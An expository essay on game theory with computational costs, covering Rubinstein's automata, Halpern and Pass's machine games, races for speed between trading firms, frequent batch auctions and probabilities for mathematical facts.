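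Finite machines must eventually repeat a cycle of moves. In the first of the proof's two main steps, Rubinstein shows that both players change their moves at the same time within this cycle. If player 1 changed its move between two rounds and player 2 did not, player 2 could use that change to keep track of time and so delete a state from its machine. The players' moves therefore either match each other in every round of the cycle or differ in every round.

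Next, Rubinstein rules out any cycle that contains only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, with at least one round of cooperation. Every state is in the cycle, so a machine can respond to a defection only by moving to some point in that cycle. The defector gets 3 instead of 2, so the response deters defection only if it skips a stretch of rounds that is better than the cycle's average. If we cut that stretch off after its last round of mutual cooperation, it is still better than average, and the same argument applies to a defection in that last round. These stretches, joined end to end, eventually make up a whole number of cycles. This is a contradiction, because each stretch is better than the cycle's average and complete cycles can only equal it.

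Cooperation becomes possible again if players can't change machines partway through. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) study Nash equilibria of the same model in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. In symmetric games with two moves per player, they find that equilibrium payoffs must still lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table, but that some equilibrium always reaches the payoffs on the main diagonal, where both players make the same move.

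A pair of identical machines shows how this can work in the prisoner's dilemma. Each starts in a defecting state and switches to cooperating once its opponent defects. If the opponent defects later, the machine returns to the defecting state and stays there until the opponent defects again. Two such machines defect in the first round and cooperate from then on, for an average payoff of 2. Against one of them, a player who always defected would get 0 and 3 in alternate rounds, an average of 1.5, and a player who always cooperated would get −1 every round. So neither player can do as well with a one-state machine. But Rubinstein's stricter solution excludes pairs like this one because the defecting state is no longer needed after the first round.

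Any such cost, however small, reduces a region of possible payoffs to parts of two lines, an effect Rubinstein and Abreu call "a striking discontinuity". Turing machines seem to behave similarly. Halpern and Pass (2018) report in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* that, under reasonable assumptions, every internal state of a player's machine has a positive chance of being reached in equilibrium.

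### Rock-paper-scissors with costly randomising

In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1 and a draw gives both players 0. In the only equilibrium of the ordinary game, both players choose each move with probability one third. Halpern and Pass subtract a small amount from a player's payoff for randomising, but nothing for playing a fixed move.

Against an opponent who mixes evenly, each move averages 0, and so does any mixture of moves. A player who always plays rock does as well as one who randomises, and avoids the charge for randomising. Against any other opponent, some fixed move is also better than randomising, because a mixture can't average more than the best move in it and still incurs the charge.

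A pair of fixed moves is not stable either. In every pair, at least one player loses or draws and would rather switch to the move that beats the opponent's. So the game has no equilibrium, however small the charge for randomising. There would be none even if players avoided randomising only to break ties between equal payoffs.

Halpern and Pass say the best fixed move is the one that beats the opponent's most likely move, but this isn't always true. If the opponent plays rock 41 percent of the time, scissors 39 percent and paper 20 percent, paper has an average payoff of 0.02, while rock has an average payoff of 0.19. The error doesn't affect their conclusion, which requires only that some fixed move be at least as good as any mixture.

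A direct charge for randomising isn't necessary. In another version, Halpern and Pass make the first 10,000 steps free, including coin tosses, and charge for any steps after that. A machine that tosses at most T coins has 2^T equally likely sequences. This number isn't divisible by 3, so the machine can't give each move a probability of exactly one third. A machine could instead toss two coins, play rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads, and start again on two tails. That gives exact thirds, but there is no limit to how many times the machine may have to start again, so it has some chance of going beyond the free steps.

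This game has no equilibrium either. If both machines mix exactly evenly, each player has a small expected cost that a fixed move would avoid. If one machine mixes unevenly, the opponent can average more than 0 against it. The uneven machine's owner then averages less than 0, but could average at least 0 with the right fixed move.

### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

The players can still come extremely close to an equilibrium. In an *ε-equilibrium*, no player could gain more than ε by switching machines. Halpern and Pass suggest that each player toss coins to choose a move, and play rock if the 10,000 free steps run out before the tosses determine one. An opponent who always played paper would then gain an average of 2^−10,000 per game.

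With a direct charge for randomising, the approximation gets worse as the charge grows. If randomising costs 0.01, two players who mix evenly could each gain 0.01 by choosing a fixed move. In the original version of the example, randomising costs 1 more than a fixed move, so anyone who randomises could gain at least 1 by stopping. Halpern and Pass note that an ε-equilibrium always exists for some ε, but this is not much help when ε is as large as the prize for winning.

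Imperfect randomness may also be good enough if the computing needed to predict it lowers the opponent's utility. In Halpern and Pass's model of serving in tennis, the server picks a side for each serve, and the receiver can guess the side or not guess. The receiver gains 1 for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one. The server uses a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches a short random string into a long sequence that observers with limited computing power can barely predict. Such generators exist if, for example, factoring is hard.

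Suppose there are 1,000 serves and the best predictor the receiver can run is right 50.1 percent of the time. The receiver gains an average of 0.002 per serve, or 2 in total. If running the predictor costs 3, the receiver is better off not guessing, and the server then has no reason to change either.

This equilibrium holds only if running the generator doesn't reduce the server's utility. Every pattern of serves scores the same against a receiver who isn't guessing, so with even a slight reduction, the server would do better to serve to the same side every time. The receiver would then start guessing. Like the second state of the grim machine, the generator only deters a move, in this case guessing, that never happens in equilibrium.

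### When randomising is free

Halpern and Pass prove that a machine game has an equilibrium if randomising is free and three other conditions hold:

- The players have a finite list of basic machines, none of which randomises.
- There are finitely many possible inputs.
- The game is *computable*, meaning that a Turing machine can calculate its probabilities and utilities to any desired accuracy.

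A player can choose a basic machine or a machine that first picks one of the basic machines at random. The random pick doesn't reduce the player's utility, but running the basic machine can reduce it substantially.

The proof treats each basic machine as a single move in an ordinary game whose payoffs already include the computing costs. That game has finitely many moves, so by John Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium, in which players may choose their moves at random. A machine must also be able to make this random choice, even though the probabilities may be irrational. Halpern and Pass use a result of the logician Alfred Tarski to show that at least one equilibrium has probabilities that a machine can calculate as accurately as it needs to. The machine divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece for each basic machine, with lengths equal to the probabilities. It then generates the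 binary digits of a random number by tossing coins, and stops once the digits show which piece the number falls in.

The machine stops with probability 1, but no fixed number of tosses is always enough. "Free" must therefore mean that any number of tosses costs nothing, which is why 10,000 free steps were not enough in rock-paper-scissors. The finite list of basic machines also matters, because a player with an endless list might always find a slightly better one.

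Free randomising may look unrealistic for people, who find it hard to be unpredictable. But Halpern and Pass mention another interpretation of a mixed equilibrium, from the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which each player uses one fixed machine and the probabilities describe what the other players believe about which machine it is. No player has to randomise, so randomising adds no computing cost.

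### Cooperation because counting costs too much

Charging for memory can also make cooperation stable in a game where free computing rules it out. Halpern and Pass study a prisoner's dilemma that lasts N rounds. In each round, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get −3 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets −5. The payoffs in round m are then multiplied by δ^m, where δ is a discount factor below 1. As in Neyman's hundred-round game, constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome if computing is free.

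In their version, each machine sees the opponent's previous move at the start of a round, so tit for tat needs no memory. A machine that does use memory costs its owner at least α. Both players using tit for tat is then an equilibrium if

α ≥ 2δ^N, 0.5 < δ < 1 and N > 2

If using memory carried no penalty, the best reply to tit for tat would be to cooperate until the last round and then defect, when the opponent can no longer retaliate. Defecting then earns 5 instead of 3 in round N, a gain of 2δ^N after discounting. To time the defection, the player must count rounds, and the memory this takes lowers utility by at least α, so counting isn't worth it when α is at least 2δ^N.

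Defecting earlier doesn't require an exact count, but it lowers the player's payoff. A player who first defects in round k gains 2δ^k and then loses at least 6δ^(k+1), because tit for tat defects in the next round. The net loss is at least 2δ^k(3δ − 1), which is positive when δ is above one third.

A player could also defect at random, which takes no memory. But after seeing the opponent cooperate, a machine without memory has the same chance of defecting in round N − 1 as in round N. If δ is above 0.5, defecting in round N − 1 loses at least 6δ^N − 2δ^(N−1), which is more than the 2δ^N gained by defecting in the last round. The condition N > 2 ensures that there is an earlier round the machine can't distinguish from the last one. With only two rounds, it could identify the first because there would be no previous move.

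With δ = 0.9, defecting in the last round is worth about 0.70 in a ten-round game and about 0.01 in a fifty-round game. If memory costs 0.1, tit for tat is an equilibrium in games of 29 rounds or more, but in shorter games a player does better by counting rounds and defecting in the last one. Discounting makes the defection worth less in a longer game, while the cost of memory stays the same. Without discounting, the last defection is always worth 2, and Halpern and Pass then need the cost of memory to grow with the length of the game. A counter for 100 rounds needs seven bits, so at 0.3 per bit it would cost 2.1, which is more than the defection is worth.

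If only one player pays for memory, that player uses tit for tat, and the other cooperates until the last round and then defects.

Tit for tat is an equilibrium in Halpern and Pass's model but not in Rubinstein's, mainly because Rubinstein's players pay for the state that stores the opponent's last move, while Halpern and Pass's players see that move for free. Halpern and Pass can add charges for computation or randomness, but only if the charges ignore small differences between machines, so that machines as simple as tit for tat remain free. If looking at the opponent's move cost anything, a player facing tit for tat would do better with a machine that cooperates without looking, and the equilibrium would fail as it does in Rubinstein's game.

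Constant defection is also an equilibrium in their game, because it needs no memory and a player who cooperates against it gets −5 instead of −3. The charge for memory makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine which equilibrium players will reach.

Halpern and Pass propose an experiment to test whether the cost of counting rounds explains how people play. Players would see a display of how many rounds remain. If they then behaved differently, that would suggest that keeping track of the round had been costly for them. Halpern and Pass note that competitive swimmers already use counters that show how many laps are left.

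### When full honesty is too expensive

In many games, the players send messages to a *mediator*, a trusted go-between who recommends an action to each player. According to the *revelation principle*, for any equilibrium of such a game, there is a mediator with whom the players can get the same result by truthfully reporting their whole inputs and then following the recommendations. Designers of auctions and voting systems can therefore consider only systems in which people report everything honestly.

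The principle can fail if reporting is costly. In Halpern and Pass's example, two players each receive an n-bit number. The numbers are either identical or agree in at most k places, where k is much smaller than n. A player gets 1 if it sends fewer than k + 2 bits and correctly guesses whether the numbers are identical, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose n is 1,000 and k is 10. If the numbers differ, they agree in at most ten places, so they differ somewhere in the first 11 bits. Each player can send the mediator its first 11 bits, learn whether the numbers match, and guess correctly every time. This is an equilibrium, since nobody can get more than 1. A player who reported all 1,000 bits would always get 0, and would do better to send nothing and guess. No mediator can change that, so a complete and truthful report is never part of an equilibrium.

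The 11-bit report and the full report would lead to the same correct guess and differ only in the cost of communicating. A designer who considered only full reports would miss a system that works perfectly. Halpern and Pass credit Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm with making a similar point in 2004.

### Equilibria that survive a faster computer

If an equilibrium depends on what computing costs, a faster computer can upset it. In their earlier draft, Halpern and Pass call a choice of machines a *p-robust ε-equilibrium* if it remains an ε-equilibrium after every p-speedup, the kind of upgrade they also use to measure what speed is worth to one agent. If computing is free, every Nash equilibrium is robust, because a faster computer changes nobody's utility.

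Tit for tat can withstand a larger fall in the cost of memory when the game is longer. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the memory needed to count rounds costs 1. In a ten-round game, tit for tat is an equilibrium because defecting in the last round gains a player only 0.70, which is less than the cost of counting. If an upgrade halves that cost to 0.5, a player can gain about 0.20 by counting rounds and defecting, so tit for tat is only a 0.2-equilibrium. In a fifty-round game, the defection gains only 0.01, so tit for tat would remain an exact equilibrium even if the cost of memory fell by a factor of 90.

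Halpern and Pass use robust equilibria to connect game theory with cryptography, where researchers try to replace a trusted mediator with a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages directly. They require that whenever honest use of the mediator is a p-robust equilibrium, running the protocol is an ε-equilibrium that produces the same actions with the same probabilities. Anyone who would rather do nothing than use the mediator must also prefer doing nothing to running the protocol, to within ε. For games with monotone utilities, and under some further conditions, they prove that these requirements are essentially equivalent to a form of *secure computation*. Roughly, a protocol is secure in this sense if a simulator that deals only with the mediator can reproduce anything a cheater achieves, with precision p as in a zero-knowledge proof, except with a small probability of error. If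 a player gained by cheating on such a protocol, they could run the simulator with the mediator instead and, after a p-speedup, gain there too, so the equilibrium with the mediator could not have been robust. One of the further conditions is that running the protocol honestly costs the same as using the mediator, which a coarse cost can ensure.

Because this equivalence covers nearly all games with monotone utilities, the protocol must be secure against players with almost any motive. Halpern and Pass note that simpler protocols may be enough when designers know more about the players. Suppose honest play is worth 0.5, successful cheating is worth at most 1, and a cheater who gets caught receives 0. A protocol that catches half of all cheaters limits the average return from cheating to 0.5, which is no better than honest play. If honest play were worth 0.9, catching one cheater in ten would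 be enough.

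## Wanting to be faster than a rival

A player's utility in a machine game can depend on the complexity of every player's machine, so a player may also want its machine to be faster than a particular rival's. Typically, though, as Halpern and Pass note, a player cares only about the complexity of its own machine.

### Four ways to compare

With two players, a comparative preference can take several forms. In the table, c_i is the number of steps player i's machine takes and c_j is the number the rival's takes.

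| What player i wants | Player i's utility |
|---|---|
| To be strictly faster | 1 if c_i < c_j, otherwise 0 |
| To be faster, with ties splitting the prize | 1 if c_i < c_j, 1/2 if c_i = c_j, otherwise 0 |
| To be faster by as much as possible | c_j − c_i |
| To be first with a correct answer | 1 if i's answer is right and either j's is wrong or c_i < c_j, otherwise 0 |

Each formula assigns a number to every combination of inputs, actions and costs, so it qualifies as a utility function in a machine game. A player with definite beliefs about the rival's machine can therefore rank its own machines by expected utility, and this ranking can't be circular. Even the machines X, Y and Z, which beat one another in a circle, have a consistent order against any given rival.

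Two players who each want to be strictly faster than the other can't both succeed. Each player's preferences are still consistent, just as two tennis players can each coherently want to win the same match.

The forms differ in how they rank machines with the same output. Suppose a player can choose machine A, which takes 100 steps, or machine B, which takes 10,000. A player who wants the largest margin always prefers A, because the rival's step count, c_j, is the same whichever machine the player picks. The player therefore makes the same choices as an agent who loses one unit of utility per step and doesn't care about the rival.

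A player who wants the prize prefers A only if the rival takes between 100 and 10,000 steps. Whichever machine it uses, the player loses to a rival that takes 50 steps and beats one that takes 20,000. Wanting to be faster than a rival is therefore not always a reason to choose the faster machine.

Wanting to be the first to answer correctly can also lead players to choose less accurate machines. In an invented example, two players receive the same number, and the first to answer correctly wins a prize of 1, which they split if they tie. Steps do not directly reduce utility. Each player can use machine A, which is always right, or machine C, which takes five steps and is right on 95 percent of inputs.

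A player working alone would use A. Against a rival using A, however, a player averages 0.95 with C and 0.5 with A. Against a rival using C, it averages 0.475 with C and 0.05 with A. Two players using C tie because their machines are right on the same inputs. C does better in both cases, so both players choose it. They average 0.475 each instead of the 0.5 they would get if both used A, and one time in 20 neither gives a right answer.

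A large enough penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer loses 10, C averages 0.45 against A and −0.025 against another C, so A is better in both cases.

### Slowing the rival down

In the basic machine game, a player cannot change how many steps the rival's machine takes. Halpern and Pass extend the game by letting machines send each other messages through a go-between that only passes them on. The computing resources a machine uses can then depend on the messages it receives, so one player can make another's machine use more.

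A player who wants to be faster than its rival may gain a lot by slowing the rival down, while a player who cares only about its own steps gains nothing from this. Monotonicity allows this because it restricts only how utility responds to the player's *own* cost.

Suppose a player's machine takes 10,000 steps and a rival's takes 100. The player would normally lose, but it would win if it could first get the rival to spend 20,000 steps on something else. It might do this by sending the rival a long number to factor, as Alice does to Bob in Fortnow and Santhanam's game.

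However, a rival can ignore the messages to avoid being slowed down, because a machine's cost in Halpern and Pass's model depends only on the messages it reads. The tactic works only if the rival needs something in the messages.

A player may want to be faster than a rival when the two are exchanging secrets. Halpern and Pass discuss protocols in which the players release their secrets gradually, so that if one stops early, both need a similar amount of computing to find the rest. Suppose each secret is 100 bits long and the players take turns revealing one bit. One player stops when it is missing 20 bits and the other is missing 21. If they can recognise the right answer, the first can find its missing bits by trying up to about a million combinations, and the second by trying up to about two million. A player who dislikes computing has no reason to stop early, because it could get the remaining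 bits without any search by continuing the exchange.

But a player who likes to see its rival compute might stop and give up the secret it was going to receive, leaving the rival to search. Halpern and Pass therefore assume, in a footnote, that players prefer getting the output to not getting it, even if they could trick others into computing for a long time.

The assumption is less demanding than it may seem, because a sensible rival won't search for longer than the secret is worth. Suppose each secret is worth 10 to the player who receives it, and each player also gets 0.0001 times its margin in steps. The rival won't begin a search that it expects to take more than 100,000 steps, because it would lose more than 10 by searching. The trickster can therefore gain at most 10 from the rival's search, and must give up a secret worth 10 to gain that. If the rival valued its secret at 1,000, it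 would carry out the whole search. At one combination per step, that takes about a million steps on average, so the trickster would gain about 105.

### Paying for speed

Faster machines often cost more to buy or prepare, so complexity here is a pair of numbers, a machine's running time and its price. A player's utility is its share of the prize minus the price of its machine.

In another invented example, two players each choose between a slow machine, which is free, and a fast one, which costs 0.3. Both machines give the same output. The faster player wins a prize of 1, and the players split it if they tie.

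If both players choose slow machines, each gets 0.5. A player who buys a fast machine while the rival stays slow gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the rival gets nothing. If both buy fast machines, they tie and each gets 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Buying the fast machine is better whatever the rival does, since 0.7 is more than 0.5 and 0.2 is more than 0. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players buy fast machines and each ends up with 0.2 instead of 0.5.

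A higher price can make both players better off. Upgrading always adds 0.5 to a player's expected share of the prize, because it turns a tie into a win or a loss into a tie. At a price of 0.49, both players buy speed and keep 0.01 each, whereas at 0.51 neither buys it and each keeps 0.5. A tax that raised the price from 0.3 to 0.55 would therefore help both players by stopping them from buying speed, so neither would pay the tax.

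Now suppose there is also a third machine, which is faster still and costs 0.6. The table shows a player's utility for each combination.

| Own machine | Rival is slow | Rival is fast | Rival is fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, free | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, costs 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Fastest, costs 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The best reply to a slow machine is a fast one, to a fast machine the fastest, and to the fastest machine the slow one. Matching the fastest machine would only produce a tie, which is worth less than the utility lost by running it. So whichever pair of machines the players choose, at least one player would rather switch.

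The game does have an equilibrium if players can choose at random for free. Each picks the slow machine with probability 0.4, the fast one with probability 0.2 and the fastest with probability 0.4. Against such a rival, every machine averages 0.2:

- slow: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2
- fast: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.2
- fastest: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.2

No other equilibrium exists. The reason is easier to see if, as Ben-Sasson and colleagues suppose, each player pays the price of its machine to the rival. The payoffs then always add up to 1. Compared with an even split, a fast machine gains 0.2 against a slow one, the fastest gains 0.2 against a fast one, and a slow one gains 0.1 against the fastest. The race is then rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, which has only one equilibrium. Any charge for randomising removes that equilibrium, as it does in ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

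Each player spends an average of 0.3 on speed in this equilibrium, the same average as in the race with two speeds. The third machine makes the winner harder to predict but makes neither player better or worse off.

### Contests and positional goods

Economists call a competition like this a contest. The players spend money or effort to win a prize, and the loser usually can't recover what it spent. With a wider choice of speeds, two players can together spend as much as the prize is worth. Suppose the prize is worth 1, each player can spend any amount on speed, and whoever spends more is faster and wins. If the rival's spending is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a player who spends x in that range wins with probability x, for an average gain of x − x = 0. Spending more than 1 only loses money. So if both players choose their spending at random in this way, neither can do better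 by changing. Each spends 0.5 on average, so their combined spending averages 1, the full value of the prize.

Being the fastest is also a *positional good*, one whose value depends on how it compares with what other people have. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in the 1970s. A shorter wait isn't positional. If everyone's computer doubles in speed for free, everyone who wants an earlier answer is better off, but players who want a prize for being faster gain nothing, because they finish in the same order as before.

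Under the margin formula, an equal upgrade to both computers hurts the leader. A leads B by 9,900 steps. Doubling the speed of both computers cuts that lead to 4,950, so A's score falls by 4,950 and B's rises by the same amount.

In the race with priced machines, the players could avoid the waste by agreeing to stay slow. Each would then get 0.5, but either could get 0.7 by secretly buying a fast machine, so the penalty for breaking the agreement would have to be more than 0.2. Alternatively, the prize could be awarded in a way that doesn't depend on speed, such as by tossing a coin.

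The spending is wasteful only because nobody else benefits from a faster answer. When two laboratories race to develop a vaccine, the loser's spending may still be worthwhile if the competition brings the vaccine to patients sooner.

### Races between trading firms

Trading firms race each other on stock exchanges many times a day. Suppose a firm is offering to sell shares at £10.00 when news arrives that makes them worth £10.02. The firm tries to cancel its offer while other firms try to buy at the old price, which traders call *sniping*. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the firm whose message arrives first gets the extra 2 pence per share. The news is often public, such as a change in the price of a related contract in Chicago.

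*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argues that the race for speed is a symptom of this market design. Even if every firm saw the news at the same instant and had the same technology, the exchange would still process one message first, so each firm has a reason to be slightly faster than the rest. Firms have invested in microwave links, undersea cables, trading programs built into hardware, and sites next to exchanges.

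Such races are hard to study because ordinary market records show only the orders that succeed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, instead used the messages sent between firms and the stock exchange, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel and so show the losers of each race as well as the winner.

In the working-paper version, Aquilina and colleagues (2021) describe 43 days of trading on the London Stock Exchange in 2015, with about 2.2 billion messages covering Britain's 350 largest listed companies. They counted an event as a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second could not be a reaction to the first. The longest gap they allowed averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths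 of a second) and never exceeded 500.

Traders raced about 537 times a day, or about once a minute, over shares in the average company in the FTSE 100, an index of the 100 largest. The winner's lead over the first loser had a median of 46 microseconds and a mean of 79, but the most common lead was 5 to 10. In about 4 percent of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers changed the order. Races took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day for the average company, but they accounted for about 22 percent of the trading in FTSE 100 shares by value.

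Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of both the wins and the losses. This is roughly what the model predicts for rivals that have all bought the same speed, since each should win some races and lose others. The six firms also did about 80 percent of the trading against posted offers in races, but had posted only about 42 percent of those offers. Most of the other offers came from firms that were rarely fast enough to win. A slower firm can still make offers if its prices allow for the losses from sniping, much as staying slow was the best reply to the fastest machine.

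A trading race is more like a contest with a fixed prize than one that pays more for a bigger lead. A firm that is 5 microseconds ahead can buy the same shares at the same price as one that is 500 microseconds ahead. The average prize was only about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of races when Aquilina and colleagues compared the race price with the market price a second later.

But small prizes add up. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races were worth about £60 million a year in the UK, and about $4.8 billion in stock markets worldwide in 2018. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how a race is defined. They extrapolated it from London, although exchanges differ in their rules and in how many places trade the same share. It also leaves out other assets, such as currencies and government bonds. Budish and colleagues had earlier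 valued one kind of trade, between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the index, at about $75 million a year.

These amounts are prizes, not what firms spend on speed. Firms competing for $4.8 billion might spend nearly all of it on getting faster, as in the contest where players can spend any amount, or they might keep a large share as profit. Other investors pay for the prizes, because firms that expect sniping protect themselves by leaving a wider gap between the prices at which they buy and sell. Aquilina and colleagues put the prizes at 0.42 *basis points* of all trading, which is £42 for every £1 million traded.

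### Auctions every tenth of a second

Trading firms want speed for the money it brings. If the exchange stopped rewarding a lead of a few microseconds, a firm with no other use for the lead should stop paying for it. To remove that reward, Budish and colleagues propose *frequent batch auctions*, in which the exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then carry out all the matching trades at a single price. This resembles the thought experiment in which an agent's outputs are held until noon, except that the wait is much shorter.

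Suppose one firm reacts to news 10 microseconds sooner than another, and an auction is held every 100,000 microseconds. Only the faster firm gets its order in on time if the news arrives in a certain 10-microsecond window before the auction, which has a one in 10,000 chance of happening when news arrives at a random moment. Otherwise, both firms' orders go into the same auction and compete on price. If shares on offer at £10.00 are now worth £10.02, buyers will bid the price up towards £10.02, and the seller also has more time to cancel.

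Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating these races would reduce the market's cost of *liquidity*, roughly what investors pay to be able to trade at once, by 17 percent. The estimate ranges from 7 to 42 percent depending on how they define a race. They calculated it from data on continuous trading, not by observing an exchange that switched to batch auctions. The calculation assumes that prices can adjust by any amount, but exchanges set a minimum price step. If that step keeps the gap between buying and selling prices from narrowing, investors might benefit instead from more shares on offer at each price.

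Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) also sent a draft of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. In the accompanying letter, they argue that continuous markets implicitly treat computers and communications as infinitely fast, while batching "respects the limits of computers". They expect batching to make brief, sudden crashes less likely because more shares or contracts would be on offer at each price.

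Some in the industry deny that there is much of a problem. Bill Harts, the head of a lobby group for high-frequency traders, said in 2016 that "widespread latency arbitrage is a myth", using the industry's term for profiting from these races. Aquilina and colleagues found that the races are common, but they think the cost is too small for ordinary households to worry about when saving for retirement, though it matters to large investors. They also acknowledge that the move from human to electronic trading has lowered trading costs overall, and they argue that batch auctions would keep the useful parts of automated trading.

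Budish helped devise the remedy and estimate its benefits, so independent studies would be especially useful. Aquilina and colleagues call for other researchers and regulators to repeat the analysis in other markets. They report that regulators do not broadly agree on which rules, if any, would be appropriate. The few firms that profit from the races have a strong incentive to oppose change.

Another difficulty is that the same stocks trade in many places, including 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues in the United States. If only one exchange switched to batch auctions, firms could keep racing on the others, and prices there could change while orders waited for the next auction.

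## Choosing well when running times are unknown

A trading firm can time its own messages to the microsecond, but an agent about to run an unfamiliar program on a new input is usually less sure how long it will take. The program, the input and the computer together determine the running time, so it is a mathematical fact, just as it is a fact that 97 is prime. But often the only sure way to learn the running time is to run the program, and by then the agent has already used the time and computing resources it was deciding whether to use.

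### Probabilities for mathematical facts

Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of doubt. Every state of the world in it obeys the laws of arithmetic, so true statements of arithmetic have probability 1 and false ones have probability 0. Halpern and Pass drop this requirement. In their model, a state specifies what each machine outputs, how long it takes and what the right answer is, and any of these can be mathematically wrong. For example, a composite number may count as prime in one state, and a machine that needs a million steps may halt after a thousand in another. Philosophers call such states "impossible possible worlds".

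In their main example, the agent has to decide whether a number below 2^40 is prime. A right answer is worth 10, passing is worth 1, and taking more than 2^20 steps subtracts 10. Suppose the agent knows that a machine is always right, but thinks it has only a 2/3 chance of finishing on time. Running it is worth

(2/3) × 10 + (1/3) × (10 − 10) ≈ 6.7

which is much better than passing. If the chance of finishing on time is p, the machine is worth 10p, so the agent should run it whenever p is above 0.1.

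The figure of 2/3 could mean two things. An agent that has not yet seen the number may know that the machine is on time for two thirds of all inputs, which is ordinary uncertainty about the input. An agent that has seen the number may still be unsure whether the machine is on time for it, even though one of the two possibilities contradicts mathematics. The calculation is the same in both cases, but only the second needs impossible states.

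The threshold of 0.1 applies only if the agent has to let the machine run to the end. The agent could instead use a machine with a timer, which runs the same test and passes just before the deadline if it has no answer. Its expected utility is 10p + (1 − p), or 7 when p is 2/3, which is better than passing at once for any p above zero. Because steps before the deadline don't reduce utility, the agent doesn't need to predict the running time.

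A prediction matters again if every step lowers utility. Suppose each step subtracts 0.0001, there is no deadline, and the test either finishes in exactly 10,000 steps or takes far longer. If the agent sets a timer for 10,000 steps, it loses 1 from the steps whether or not it gets an answer. Trying the test is worth 9p, which is better than passing only if p is above 1/9.

The model includes no method for choosing p. Logic cannot supply it, because logic would make it 0 or 1. In practice an agent might estimate p from experience, for example that the machine was on time for 20 of the last 30 numbers of similar length.

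### Choosing before or after seeing the input

For any single input, some machine prints the right answer at once without computing anything. An agent that chooses its machine after seeing the input could therefore do better than one that chooses beforehand, as in the earlier example with odd numbers between 2^100 and 2^101.

That example, as published in *Algorithmic Rationality*, contains some slips. Halpern and Pass subtract the cost of running time from the payoff, but they give a slow machine a cost of −2. This would make a correct test worth 2 − (−2) = 4, so the agent should always run it. The cost should be +2, so that the test is worth 0 and declining is worth 1. They also give 0 as the best output for a prime, although in their coding 1 means "prime" and 0 means "composite". With these corrections, their conclusion holds. The best choice beforehand is to decline, although for each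 particular number one of the two fixed answers earns the full 2.

But an agent that sees the number still does not know which fixed answer is right. Halpern and Pass allow for this by adding a state in which the number is prime and another in which it is composite. About 2.9 percent of odd numbers of this size are prime. If a wrong answer loses 1,000, answering "composite" without testing is worth about −27, so an agent that knows nothing else about the number should decline even after seeing it. (In this variant Halpern and Pass reduce the loss to 2, which would make "composite" worth about 1.89 and so the best response both before and after.)

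Whether an agent chooses a machine before or after seeing the input can matter, even if the agent doesn't know the answer. Suppose machine A always needs 100 steps, while machine D needs 20 on short inputs and 50,000 on long ones. If one input in a hundred is long, an agent choosing beforehand should pick A. An agent that sees the input first can use D for short inputs and A for long ones, for an average of 20.8 steps.

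A single machine could do the same by checking the length of the input and then running either D or A. If the check takes five steps, this machine averages 25.8 steps. Choosing afterwards still has an advantage only because its average leaves out the five steps the agent used to look at the input.

Which assumption is better depends on the case. A bank that installs one program for millions of transactions has to choose it before seeing them. Someone with a single number to test can look at the number before choosing a program, but the total computation should then include the work of examining it.

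### Information that only saves computing

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it raises the expected utility of the agent's best choice. Halpern and Pass illustrate this with an investor who can buy a bond worth 1 or a stock worth 3 with probability 2/3 and −4 with probability 1/3. The stock averages 2/3, so the investor should buy the bond. An investor who learned beforehand how the stock would do could buy the stock when it will be worth 3 and the bond otherwise, for an average of (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 1 = 7/3. The information is worth 7/3 − 1 = 4/3.

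By this measure, a hint that gives the first 20 of the 40 binary digits in the safe's combination is worth nothing, because it does not make any secret more likely than another. Yet Halpern and Pass show that the hint has a high value for an agent with limited computing power. Suppose the agent has time for 2^20 attempts. Without the hint, its chance of getting the $1,000,000 secret is one in 2^20, which is worth about 95 cents. With the hint, it can try every remaining combination, so it is certain to succeed.

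Each digit doubles the chance of success until the search fits within the time limit, so the first digit adds about 95 cents and the twentieth adds $500,000. A twenty-first would add nothing, because the agent could already open the safe in time.

A prediction of a machine's running time is also valuable only because it saves computing. The test finishes in 10,000 steps with probability 2/3 and otherwise takes far longer. With a charge of 0.0001 per step, trying it with a timer is worth 6. An agent that could learn in advance whether the test would finish would run it only in that case and pass otherwise, for an average of (2/3) × 9 + (1/3) × 1 ≈ 6.33, so the prediction is worth 0.33. It would be worth 0.89 to an agent that put the chance at 1/9, because trying and passing are equally good for that agent without the prediction.

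Halpern and Pass also estimate the value of being told an algorithm that is always right and on time. They put it at close to 9 if primes and non-primes are equally likely, because they expect the agent's own best method to be worth little more than passing. This estimate seems too high. If the non-primes are a random sample of those below 2^40, about 52 percent of them are even. A machine that answers "not prime" to even numbers and passes on the rest is worth about 3.3, so the perfect algorithm adds at most 6.7.

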